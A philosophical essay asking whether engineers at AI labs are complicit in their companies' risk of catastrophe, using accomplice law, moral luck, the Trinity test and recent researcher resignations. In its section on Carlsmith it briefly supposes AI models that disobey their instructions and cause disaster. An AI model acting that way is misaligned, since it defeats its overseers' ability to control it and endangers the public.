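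If this excused her, it would excuse all 101 engineers, and a company could excuse its whole staff by hiring one more person than it needed. Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks hit a window at the same moment, and either would have broken it, each throw is a cause of the breaking. Kaiserman's definition also counts each engineer as a cause, because any 100 of them were enough, 99 were not, and each belongs to many groups of 100. An engineer whose code the company never ran belongs to no such group, and is in the same position as the friend whose revolver stayed in the drawer.

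Kaiserman uses an American case, *State v. Tally*, to show how a helper can matter even when nobody can prove he made a difference. Four brothers rode to another town to kill a man, and Tally stopped a telegraph operator from sending the man a warning. The brothers shot him dead. The court held Tally guilty even though the state could not prove the warning would have saved the man. It was enough that Tally had taken away "a single chance of life". Kutz thinks Tally's help was probably redundant and so did not cause the death. Kaiserman replies that if Tally removed a possible escape, his help can't have been redundant.

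The court's reasoning applies well to the engineer, since she too may have slightly reduced people's chance of surviving. But Tally acted against one man, who then died, and his help may have mattered a great deal, while hers might be one of a thousand contributions. Katz discusses shoppers who buy products made through wrongdoing on such a large scale that a single purchase makes no difference. He argues that each purchase still contributes to the wrong, but admits that the contribution may be so small that we need some other reason to object to it. We have another reason to object to the engineer's contribution, because she has joined in the project, while the shopper only wants the product.

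## Does complicity depend on whether the catastrophe happens?

Suppose the engineer's company launches its system with an unjustified 5% risk of catastrophe. Ten years later, the system has either proved harmless or killed billions of people. The engineer did the same work with the same beliefs in both futures, and after the launch she had no influence over which one happened.

The outcome could affect whether an employee is complicit at all, what she is complicit in, how much blame she deserves, and what she owes or what punishment she could face. It may affect one of these without affecting the others.

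### Whether she is complicit, and in what

If imposing an unjustified risk is wrong in itself, the company's wrong and the engineer's contribution to it don't depend on what happens after the launch. On the opposing view, that risk alone wrongs nobody, the engineer is complicit only if the catastrophe happens, so nobody can say today whether she is.

The outcome does change what she is complicit in. If the system kills people, she shares responsibility for reckless killing, not just endangerment. She would not be an accomplice to murder, because neither she nor the company meant anyone to die. She shares responsibility for the deaths only if they result from the risk she contributed to. If a rival's system kills everyone while her company's does no harm, she is still complicit only in endangering people. Similarly, if a bus had killed the stranger the next morning, the friend would not have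 been an accomplice to that death.

Lamond, in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, agrees with the legal scholar Andrew Simester that someone can be responsible for a death that depended on chance. In their view, people who deny this confuse lacking total control with having no control. A gun can jam and a victim can move, but a killer still controls whether he fires, and the victim would not have died if he hadn't. The engineer controls much less, since the company might have launched without her. That is a reason to hold her responsible for less than the company, but she did control whether she helped.

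If the catastrophe happened, the employee would not have to answer separately for endangering and killing each person who died. Lamond describes endangering a person as "nested" in killing him, because both involve the same act, victim and reasons. Anyone who survived could still complain separately of having been endangered.

### Would a catastrophe make her more to blame?

Outcome luck is the part of how an act turns out that the agent did not control. Much of the modern debate about it began with the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams. Nagel saw a conflict between two common beliefs. One is that we can't judge people for what they don't control. The other is that a careless driver who kills a child has done something much worse than an equally careless driver who gets home safely, although the only difference was where the child was standing. People also don't control the situations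 they face or the characters they start with, so applying the first belief strictly threatens nearly all moral judgment.

Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a driver feels when she hits a child through no fault of her own. She will feel worse than a passenger does because she was the one driving, and it would be odd if she didn't. Similarly, after an AI disaster, an employee who had reasonably thought her company's work was safe might wish for the rest of her life that she had never taken part, but her regret would not show that she deserved blame.

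Alexander and Ferzan hold that results never affect what a person deserves. Alec Walen sums up their position in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* with a line from their book: "Choice is a desert basis. Causation is not." As he presents the argument, the law should never punish people more than they deserve, and what they deserve depends on what they control. People control which risks they choose to take, but not what happens once they can no longer stop those risks. On this view, the engineer deserves the same blame in both futures.

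Lamond reads Alexander and Ferzan's book as relying on two claims rather than on a principle about control: nobody has shown that results matter, and the law's doctrines of causation are hopelessly unclear. This position is easier to defend because the other side has to prove that results matter.

Walen objects that the argument from control would excuse almost everyone. Alexander and Ferzan excuse inattention, as with the parents who forgot the bath, but they blame people who knowingly take a risk out of callousness or greed. Yet a callous person usually believes she cares enough about others, and she can't decide to stop believing it. If lack of control excuses inattention, it should excuse her too. Walen says that Alexander and Ferzan answer this only by asserting, in a footnote, that mistakes about facts excuse people but mistakes about what justifies a risk do not.

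This is a serious problem for their view of negligence, but it doesn't show that results matter. Someone could blame both the callous and the inattentive and still think that the outcome doesn't change how much blame each deserves.

Walen's own argument for counting results is that people must accept the consequences of their luck. If two people invest with equal care and only one makes a profit, the other can't demand half of it. Similarly, someone who chooses wrongly risks causing harm and having to answer for it. But the investor who made no profit was no worse an investor. The comparison shows that luck can leave equally careful people with different losses to bear, but not that equally reckless people deserve different amounts of blame.

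On Simester's view, as Lamond explains it, a person who recklessly kills is culpable for more than someone who only risks killing, but she is not more culpable. How culpable she is depends on how badly she responded to the reasons against acting, and that is settled once she acts.

Lamond finds this view odd from the perspective of someone about to take the risk. She could tell herself that although she might kill somebody, she would be no more to blame for killing than for taking the chance. He argues that she would be wrong, because she knows that killing is a worse wrong than endangering and that she may end up committing it. Whether she deserves the extra blame depends on luck, but by going ahead she chooses to take that chance and accepts that she will be more to blame if somebody dies.

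A defender of equal blame can instead say that the thought seems odd because it is self-absorbed, though it could still be true. Someone considering a 5% chance of killing billions of people should be thinking about those people rather than her own moral record.

Lamond also appeals to cases of praise. Diane gives a charity a painting valued at $5,000, knowing that one expert's disputed opinion would make it worth ten times as much. It sells for $50,000, and Lamond thinks she deserves more praise than if it had sold for $5,000. The charity has more to thank her for, but it is less clear that she was more generous.

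Neither side has a decisive argument, but they disagree only about whether a catastrophe would add to the engineer's blame. Lamond, who thinks it would, says that people are confident in blaming someone for taking an unjustified risk and are unsure only whether the result adds to the blame.

### Luck and the accomplice

Whether an accomplice's work leads to harm depends on someone else's decision as well as on chance. The table shows the possible outcomes for an engineer who has finished her work, using invented figures of a 90% chance of a launch and a 5% chance that a launch ends in catastrophe.

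| What happens | Probability | What she is complicit in |
|---|---|---|
| The company shelves the system | 10% | Nothing |
| It launches and nobody is harmed | 85.5% | Endangering people |
| It launches and the catastrophe happens | 4.5% | Endangering and killing people |

The two kinds of launch differ only by chance, while the company decides whether to launch or shelve the system and must answer for that decision. But the company's decision and the outcome of the launch both come after the engineer has acted. So anyone who says that complicity depends on a wrong by the principal already accepts that later events can change what a helper is responsible for.

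Alexander and Ferzan avoid this by dropping the concept of complicity and judging only the engineer's own risky act, which is the same in all three cases. Simester's distinction is a less drastic solution, although Lamond discusses it only for people who act on their own. On this view, luck affects the engineer's complicity, because she would be responsible for more if the company launched and for still more if people died. But she would not be a worse person or deserve more blame.

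Lamond's argument for greater blame can apply to an accomplice too, but only if she saw the danger. He calls luck "advertent" when the agent foresaw the result and "constructive" when she didn't, and he argues only that advertent luck adds to blame. If a catastrophe happened, his argument would support blaming Anna more, since she thought there was a 10% chance of one, but not Ben, who sincerely thought the chance was negligible, even if he should have known better.

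Alexander and Ferzan give an example meant to show that results don't matter, though it may be more useful for understanding complicity. A gang straps a victim behind a partition with a rifle aimed at his heart. The rifle holds nineteen blanks and one live round, in an unknown order. Twenty people who want to join the gang each pull the trigger once, and the victim dies. Alexander and Ferzan say the person who fired the live round is no more to blame than the others. Simons, who largely agrees with them about results, finds this plausible.

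Lamond answers that all twenty are responsible for the death because they all took part in something that was certain to cause it. If so, the example doesn't show that results are irrelevant, because all twenty share in the same result.

Employees of one lab are in a similar position, except that the death in the example is certain and a catastrophe is not. Suppose the gang draws its twenty rounds from a box that may contain only blanks. The participants would then all be lucky or unlucky together. Outcome luck often seems unfair because it leads us to blame people differently when they behaved alike, as with the two careless drivers. It can't create that difference between colleagues who contributed equally to the same launch, though it could between them and the staff of an equally reckless rival whose system happened to be harmless.

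### If the system proves safe

A good outcome seems to reduce the engineer's blame more than a bad one increases it. If the system harms nobody and cures diseases, people may ask what she did wrong.

Alexander and Ferzan raise a difficulty for the view that results affect blame. If bad results add to a person's blame, lucky good results should presumably reduce it. Lamond discusses a case in which David gives his sick grandmother pills that he believes will either kill or cure her. He hopes they will kill her, but they cure her. David gets no credit for the cure because he didn't want it.

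The engineer does want the cures, so her case is closer to a variation that Lamond mentions briefly. David gives his grandmother pills in the hope of curing her, but they carry a risk of death that is unreasonable in the circumstances. Lamond thinks he may be to blame even if she recovers. His good intentions make him much better than a would-be murderer, and she may be glad that he did it, but her recovery doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. Similarly, cures that arrive after a reckless launch don't justify it. Whether the launch was justified depends on how likely the cures were beforehand, compared with the danger and with what a slower launch would have offered.

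A good outcome can matter in another way, as evidence that there was never any danger. On its own it is weak evidence. Suppose people start out thinking it equally likely that a system is completely harmless and that it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If nothing goes wrong, the probability that it was harmless rises only to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53%.

One click of the hammer is likewise weak evidence about whether the revolver was loaded. But people might later learn, from better evidence than their own survival, that the system could never have caused a catastrophe. Something like this happened after the first nuclear explosion.

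### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues on the American atomic bomb project whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the surrounding air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that built the bomb, was worried enough to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. The physicist Hans Bethe calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely. In July 1945 the project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

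Accounts differ on how sure physicists were before the Trinity test that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) say in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that physicists could not rule out ignition because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. But Bethe said in a 1991 interview, which appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that it was "absolutely clear" before the test that the air would not catch fire. He thought Compton had kept worrying because Compton never saw the calculations. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of ignition at slightly less than one in three million, but Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton.

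Häggström compares the test to the release of a new AI model. He quotes a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". He says the project went ahead despite this doubt. But the report is dated August 1946, a year after the test, so nobody at Trinity could have read it. Some of its reasoning may be older, since Bethe recalled that Konopinski had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. A letter Teller wrote in October 1945 also gives Häggström's point some support. Teller thought the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a much larger bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

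The report compares how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air with how fast the air would lose energy by radiation. Where data were missing, it deliberately uses assumptions that make ignition more likely. It still finds that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", a line quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin narrows at extreme temperatures, but reaching them would have taken far bigger bombs than anyone was then considering.

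Physicists later settled the matter. Wiescher and Langanke describe how researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei in the 1950s with a purpose-built accelerator and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979, in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood showed that no nuclear explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

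A technician who wired up instruments for the Trinity nuclear test might have heard that the explosion could burn the atmosphere, and half believed it. Leaving aside whether he should have helped build a bomb, would he have been complicit in exposing the world to that risk?

If only objective risk counts, someone who worked on the Manhattan Project was not complicit in risking the ignition of the atmosphere. The chance of ignition was zero, so the project exposed nobody to that risk and there was no such wrong to share in. This would be true even if every physicist at the site had expected the atmosphere to ignite.

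If evidence-based risk counts, the answer depends on what the evidence supported in July 1945. If Bethe was right that it already ruled out ignition, the technician was again not complicit. But suppose it supported a risk of about one in three million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive, that is about 770 expected deaths, and the project would have needed a good reason to take the risk. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was no longer a good reason, because Germany had surrendered in May. If the remaining reasons were not good enough, the project wronged people by risking their lives, and the technician may have been complicit in that, even though the atmosphere could not have burned.

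The evidence-based reading seems better for judging people who take part. It lets them work out at the time whether they are doing wrong, while on the objective reading the technician might have had to wait until the 1950s or later to find out. But, as with Beth's blank, the evidence-based reading implies that the project could have wronged people by exposing them to a danger that did not exist. Someone who finds this hard to accept could say that the project was reckless but endangered nobody. The technician would then have helped reckless people without being complicit in endangerment.

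On the objective reading, later research might also show that an AI company's engineers were not complicit, but they can't count on this. The physicists could compare two rates and exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for an advanced AI system.

### If nobody is left

The outcome affects what the engineer owes more than it affects anything else. If the system harms nobody, she has no injuries to help repair, though she might owe people an apology for helping to put them at risk. If it kills thousands, the survivors could reasonably demand compensation from the company and a full account from the people who built the system. Courts might also punish some of those who built it.

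Walen gives two reasons for punishing people more severely when they cause harm, and both fit a limited disaster well. Punishment shows victims that they count, and people who were harmed need this more than people who were only endangered. Punishing those who cause harm is also more practical than trying to punish everyone who takes a wrongful risk, because there are too many such people and it is hard to prove what each of them believed.

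Neither reason applies to extinction, which would leave no victims to reassure and nobody to deter. If blame is something people do to one another, it may also seem pointless to say that extinction would make the engineer more blameworthy, since nobody would be left to blame her.

But a person can deserve blame that she never receives. If one of the last two people on a remote island murders the other, he has done something terrible even if he dies that night and no one finds the bodies. Simons similarly thinks that a terrorist who expects to die in his own attack deserves punishment, even though the threat of it can't influence him. If results can add to what people deserve, they can do so even when nobody survives to blame or punish them. Lamond's argument for counting results applies as well to extinction as to a single death, because it depends on what the agent knowingly risked and what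 then happened, not on anyone's reaction.

The absence of survivors is therefore an objection to making penalties depend on outcomes, but not to the claim that outcomes affect what people deserve. Suppose a law punished AI companies only for deaths they had caused. A company with a 5% chance of killing a thousand people would face up to a 5% chance of prosecution. A company with a 5% chance of killing everyone would face none, because there would be either no deaths to prosecute or nobody left to prosecute them. The law would do least to deter the worst risk. To punish anyone for risking extinction, the law would have to act before the catastrophe happens.

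## What follows for someone who works at a lab now?

If the engineer is complicit today, she may still be able to make the catastrophe less likely, because it hasn't happened yet. By contrast, a killer's accomplice can confess or pay compensation, but he can't undo the death.

Suppose the man with the revolver enjoyed his game and means to play it again every night. The friend can't change his part in the first night's game. But the stranger's chance of surviving six more nights is only

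(5/6)^6 ≈ 33%,

and the friend could take back the gun or call the police. Anyone who learned of the game should try to stop it, but the friend has a stronger reason than a passer-by because he helped to create the danger.

A lab's work is more like taking a risk repeatedly than taking it once, because the company keeps running its old models while it builds new ones. If an engineer there is complicit, she therefore has to decide what to do next as well as answer for what she has already done.

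### Does resigning end complicity?

If the friend moves abroad and leaves his revolver behind, he gives no further help, but the shooter still uses the revolver. Criminal law has rules for people who help with a crime and then change their minds before it happens.

Under section 2.06(6) of the US Model Penal Code, a helper is not an accomplice if he ends his involvement before the crime and makes his earlier help wholly ineffective, for example by taking back the gun. He is also not an accomplice if he ends his involvement before the crime and gives the police timely warning or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent it, even if the crime still happens.

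English courts have also required more than walking away. In a 1975 case, a burglar named Becerra gave his partner a knife to use if anyone disturbed them. When a man who lived upstairs came down, Becerra said they should go and climbed out of a window. His partner stabbed the man to death, and the court held that Becerra had left too late and done too little to withdraw. In a case two years later, a man named Grundy gave burglars information about a house some weeks before the burglary, then spent the last two weeks trying to talk them out of it. The Court of Appeal said the jury should have been allowed to decide whether he had withdrawn.

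The Code has a separate rule for people who give up an attempted crime. They must give it up completely and voluntarily, and postponing it or switching to a similar target doesn't count. By the same reasoning, an engineer who leaves one reckless lab for a better-paid job at another has not withdrawn.

These rules are a sensible moral guide, even though they don't apply to lawful work. The engineer usually can't make her earlier help ineffective, because her code belongs to the company and deleting it could be illegal and dangerous. Her remaining options are to warn people or try to prevent the harm in some other way. Even this would end her complicity only in wrongs that the company has not yet committed. If it launched a dangerous system last year using her code, she is complicit in that launch whatever she does now.

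Her old work also matters less as time passes. If the company replaces half of its training code every year, only an eighth of what she wrote will be left after three years.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that he felt he could no longer take part in the race towards AI that improves itself. Resigning prevents any further complicity if complicity is a matter of taking part, as Kutz thinks, but it may not be enough if complicity is a matter of contributing, because both companies may still be using Coxon's research.

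Coxon also tried to change what the companies do. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he accepted his resignation alone would not slow the race. But he urged researchers at other labs to "call for different conditions", and according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he suggested agreements between labs or a temporary ban on some advances. His post announcing his departure had more than 115 million views within about a day. Under the Model Penal Code's standards, the public warning would count for more than the resignation because it was an effort to prevent the harm.

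None of this means Coxon admitted to being complicit. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared that racing would force it to do so later. People can resign because they don't want to become complicit, without thinking they already are. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up the money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the danger.

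An employee's work can also keep making a lab safer after they leave. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he resigned earlier in 2026. In a farewell letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, he listed the defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that he had helped to develop and put into use. The company keeps such defences when someone like Sharma leaves, but it loses that person's help in improving them.

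### Speaking out without leaving

Employees can also warn the public while keeping their jobs. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed an open letter asking the government for stricter rules and a slower pace until companies can better ensure new models are safe, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*, a Czech article about Coxon's resignation.

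Signing such a letter is not an admission of complicity either. A factory owner can campaign for a limit on pollution and keep her factory running until the limit applies to her competitors too. She may believe she does no wrong in the meantime, and a lab employee may believe the same. But if an employee thinks her company is already wronging people, signing a letter doesn't end her contribution to that wrong. The legal rules on withdrawal would not cover her, because they require people to stop helping as well as to raise the alarm.

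Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further than signing a letter by publicly agreeing with Coxon and admitting that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, thinks the two men face the same dilemma. Both believe the risk is real, but a company that stops alone leaves the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon did not think this was a good enough reason to stay, but Hubinger did.

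Hubinger's statement is useful to the public because he is in a position to know whether such a plan exists. But being candid about a danger doesn't justify helping to create it. Hubinger's better defence is that his job is to reduce the danger.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025, when he was about to start at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a much longer defence of working at a lab. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. At Anthropic he would help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

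In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit probability that the technology frontier AI labs are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He says Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person.

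He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and says it amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. He doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He suggests that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years while researchers learned to make superintelligence safer. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else might build it anyway.

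He joined partly because he thought the job suited him and might matter a great deal. He argues that writing better instructions for models could help, because a model could cause a catastrophe by following bad ones, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he wished for. This is his reply to the objection that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions. The instructions may also affect how easily people seeking power can misuse a model. He also expected to learn how a lab works in practice, after years of writing about labs from outside.

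Another reason is that Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading lab can study alarming behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds and set an example for the industry. He thinks these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that the comparison also depends on what its staff would be doing instead. He admits he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like.

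He would not necessarily refuse the job even if Anthropic did more harm than good. In a footnote, he says that if only consequences matter, the main reason to avoid a harmful organisation is that a new employee will probably strengthen whatever it is already doing. Particular jobs can be exceptions, although people have to allow for bias when they judge their own. But a job with good consequences might still break a moral rule. It might also be a mistake because other people in his position may reason as he does, which would in effect make his choice a policy for all of them.

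Carlsmith doesn't work through these two problems. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to work on safety at AI companies. If they are, showing that an organisation does more harm than good is not enough to show that nobody should work there. The intuition is weak support, since most people are inclined to think well of those they know. It is also about people who work on safety, so it offers little help to an engineer whose job is to make models more capable.

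He takes several other objections seriously. He accepts that he is adding to an unhealthy concentration of safety researchers at one company. He worries that people will treat his decision as an endorsement, and wrote the post partly to say how far that endorsement goes. He negotiated the freedom to publish without the company's approval unless he is writing about his work there, and says that losing the ability to write publicly as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, but recognised that a salary and shares might still influence him.

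Readers disagreed about whether Carlsmith had answered the objections. One commenter said his post read like a full justification for turning the job down and ignored the option of working against the company, for example by campaigning for an international treaty. The same commenter accused him of rationalising something he knew to be unconscionable. Another replied that Carlsmith might simply weigh the arguments differently.

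Carlsmith does discuss this option. He supports global restraint, but thinks the world also needs research on how to make AI safe, and that people inside labs can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger. The commenter still has a point. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chooses not to explain his thinking on that, so readers can't check an important step in his argument.

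Someone else asked what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. Carlsmith says such a time may come and wishes he were more confident that the company would drop out then, but he gives no specific conditions.

### Not complicit, or complicit but justified?

Carlsmith writes about whether his choice is good and permissible, and does not discuss complicity as such. His two defences have different implications for complicity.

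If Anthropic does no wrong, Carlsmith has nothing to be complicit in. But a company can do more good than harm and still do wrong. A hospital might save thousands of lives and also experiment on a few patients without their consent. The good the hospital did overall would not excuse a nurse who helped with the experiments. Carlsmith would need to show that Anthropic is justified in imposing this particular risk, presumably because the total risk would be higher without the company. He leans towards that view but isn't sure of it.

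Carlsmith's remark that no private company should be in this position doesn't settle whether Anthropic wrongs people by taking such risks. The bystander who took a bullet out of the gang's revolver and then had to pull the trigger may have acted rightly, even though he should never have been in that position. Carlsmith could instead be criticising governments for letting companies take these risks.

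His second defence applies if Anthropic does wrong people. It is hard to believe that his own work would then contribute nothing to the wrong, because designing Claude's character may make it safer but also helps Anthropic build and sell its models. Carlsmith also knows the danger as well as almost anyone. So if Anthropic does wrong people, he would be complicit, and he would need the kind of justification that Goodin and Lepora give for aid agencies that deal with warlords.

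So if the risk Anthropic creates is justified, Carlsmith is not complicit. If it isn't, he is complicit but may be justified in working there, provided his work reduces the danger and he could not do more good elsewhere. Since he doubts whether Anthropic is good for the world, he can't assume he isn't complicit.

People who are not complicit have no special obligation to those at risk. An employee who is complicit but justified should keep checking that the justification still holds, try to reduce the danger she is contributing to, and leave if the justification fails. Carlsmith accepts at least part of this. He hopes that if he decides joining was a mistake, he will "simply admit that I messed up" and leave.

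Anna, the engineer who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe, has a harder case to make. Her training code makes models more capable, so she can't point to the work itself as protection. She might say that staying gives her influence. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that her work adds a risk of one in two million because the company could almost certainly replace her. The next launch carries a 5% risk, and if she stays, she might persuade her managers to delay it until they have cut this to 2.5%. She reduces the total risk if her chance of persuading them is more than

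(1 ÷ 2,000,000) ÷ 0.025 = 1 in 50,000.

Almost anyone can believe she has a one-in-50,000 chance of changing her managers' minds, so nearly the whole staff of a reckless company could pass this test and carry on as before. Anna should also ask herself whether she has raised her concerns and whether anyone acted on them. She should ask whether she has decided what would make her leave, and whether she has told someone who will remind her. Influence should also be her reason for staying, as Gardner's treatment of arms dealers suggests. As an example of a bad excuse, Carlsmith describes someone who says that others will build superintelligence anyway and that he wants to be part of the action.

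### What blame is fitting while the outcome is open?

MacInnes argues in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* that if AI wipes out humanity, the culprits will be the people who promoted it, developed it and imposed it on everyone else. Some critics think people should call lab employees evil now, and shun them until they leave and speak out against their former employers.

The critics point out that people direct moral anger at other people more readily than at abstract forces such as competition. Someone who says the labs are endangering every child on Earth but stays on friendly terms with their staff may not seem to believe it. Shame also played a part in movements against slavery and landmines. Police and officials would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence, and they might be unwilling to do so unless they thought breaking it was wrong.

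Critics also compare lab employees with people who work for tobacco companies. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is as many as tobacco would cause in a century at that rate. But tobacco is certain to kill people, while people disagree about whether the risk from AI is anywhere near 10%.

One reply is that people can do something terrible without being evil. An employee can be complicit even if she took the job hoping to prevent a disaster.

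Shaming people might also fail. Lab employees have friends and colleagues who admire their work, so they can ignore strangers who call them evil. Those with the strongest consciences might leave first, and the company would keep the people who cared least. But a company that conscientious people refuse to join might also struggle to hire good engineers and progress more slowly. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Even if stigma slowed the labs, that would show only that it was useful, not that employees deserved it, since shaming innocent people can also change how others behave.

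The uncertainty about the risk is a further reason for restraint. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab's risk is unjustified. If it is, he thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee has no good justification for her own part. The probability that she deserves blame is then

0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

If he publicly denounces her as evil, he takes a 70% risk of denouncing someone who deserves no blame. It would be strange to do this in the name of not imposing unjustified risks on others. Asking her to explain herself is much easier to defend, because it does her little harm if she has a good answer.

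Critics can blame employees before a catastrophe happens, even without agreement about how likely it is. If Anna stays only for the salary, they can already criticize her on the basis of her own beliefs. They can fairly ask Ben how carefully he has looked into the risk, and ask Clara why she hasn't looked into it.

Coxon's description of his former colleagues suggests that they differ in this way too. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but feel locked in a race. If he is right, more of Anthropic's staff resemble Anna. They might then deserve more blame than their counterparts at OpenAI if their reasons for staying are bad, even if Anthropic is the more careful company. But this is one person's impression of two large workforces, and he spent only four months at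 Anthropic, so it can't replace asking individual employees what they believe and why they stay.

While a catastrophe can still be avoided, an employee can respond to blame by changing what she does. If she gives good reasons for staying, her critics should accept them. If she has no good reasons but stops contributing and tries to prevent the next dangerous launch, her critics have much less reason to shun her, though she remains answerable for her part in earlier launches.
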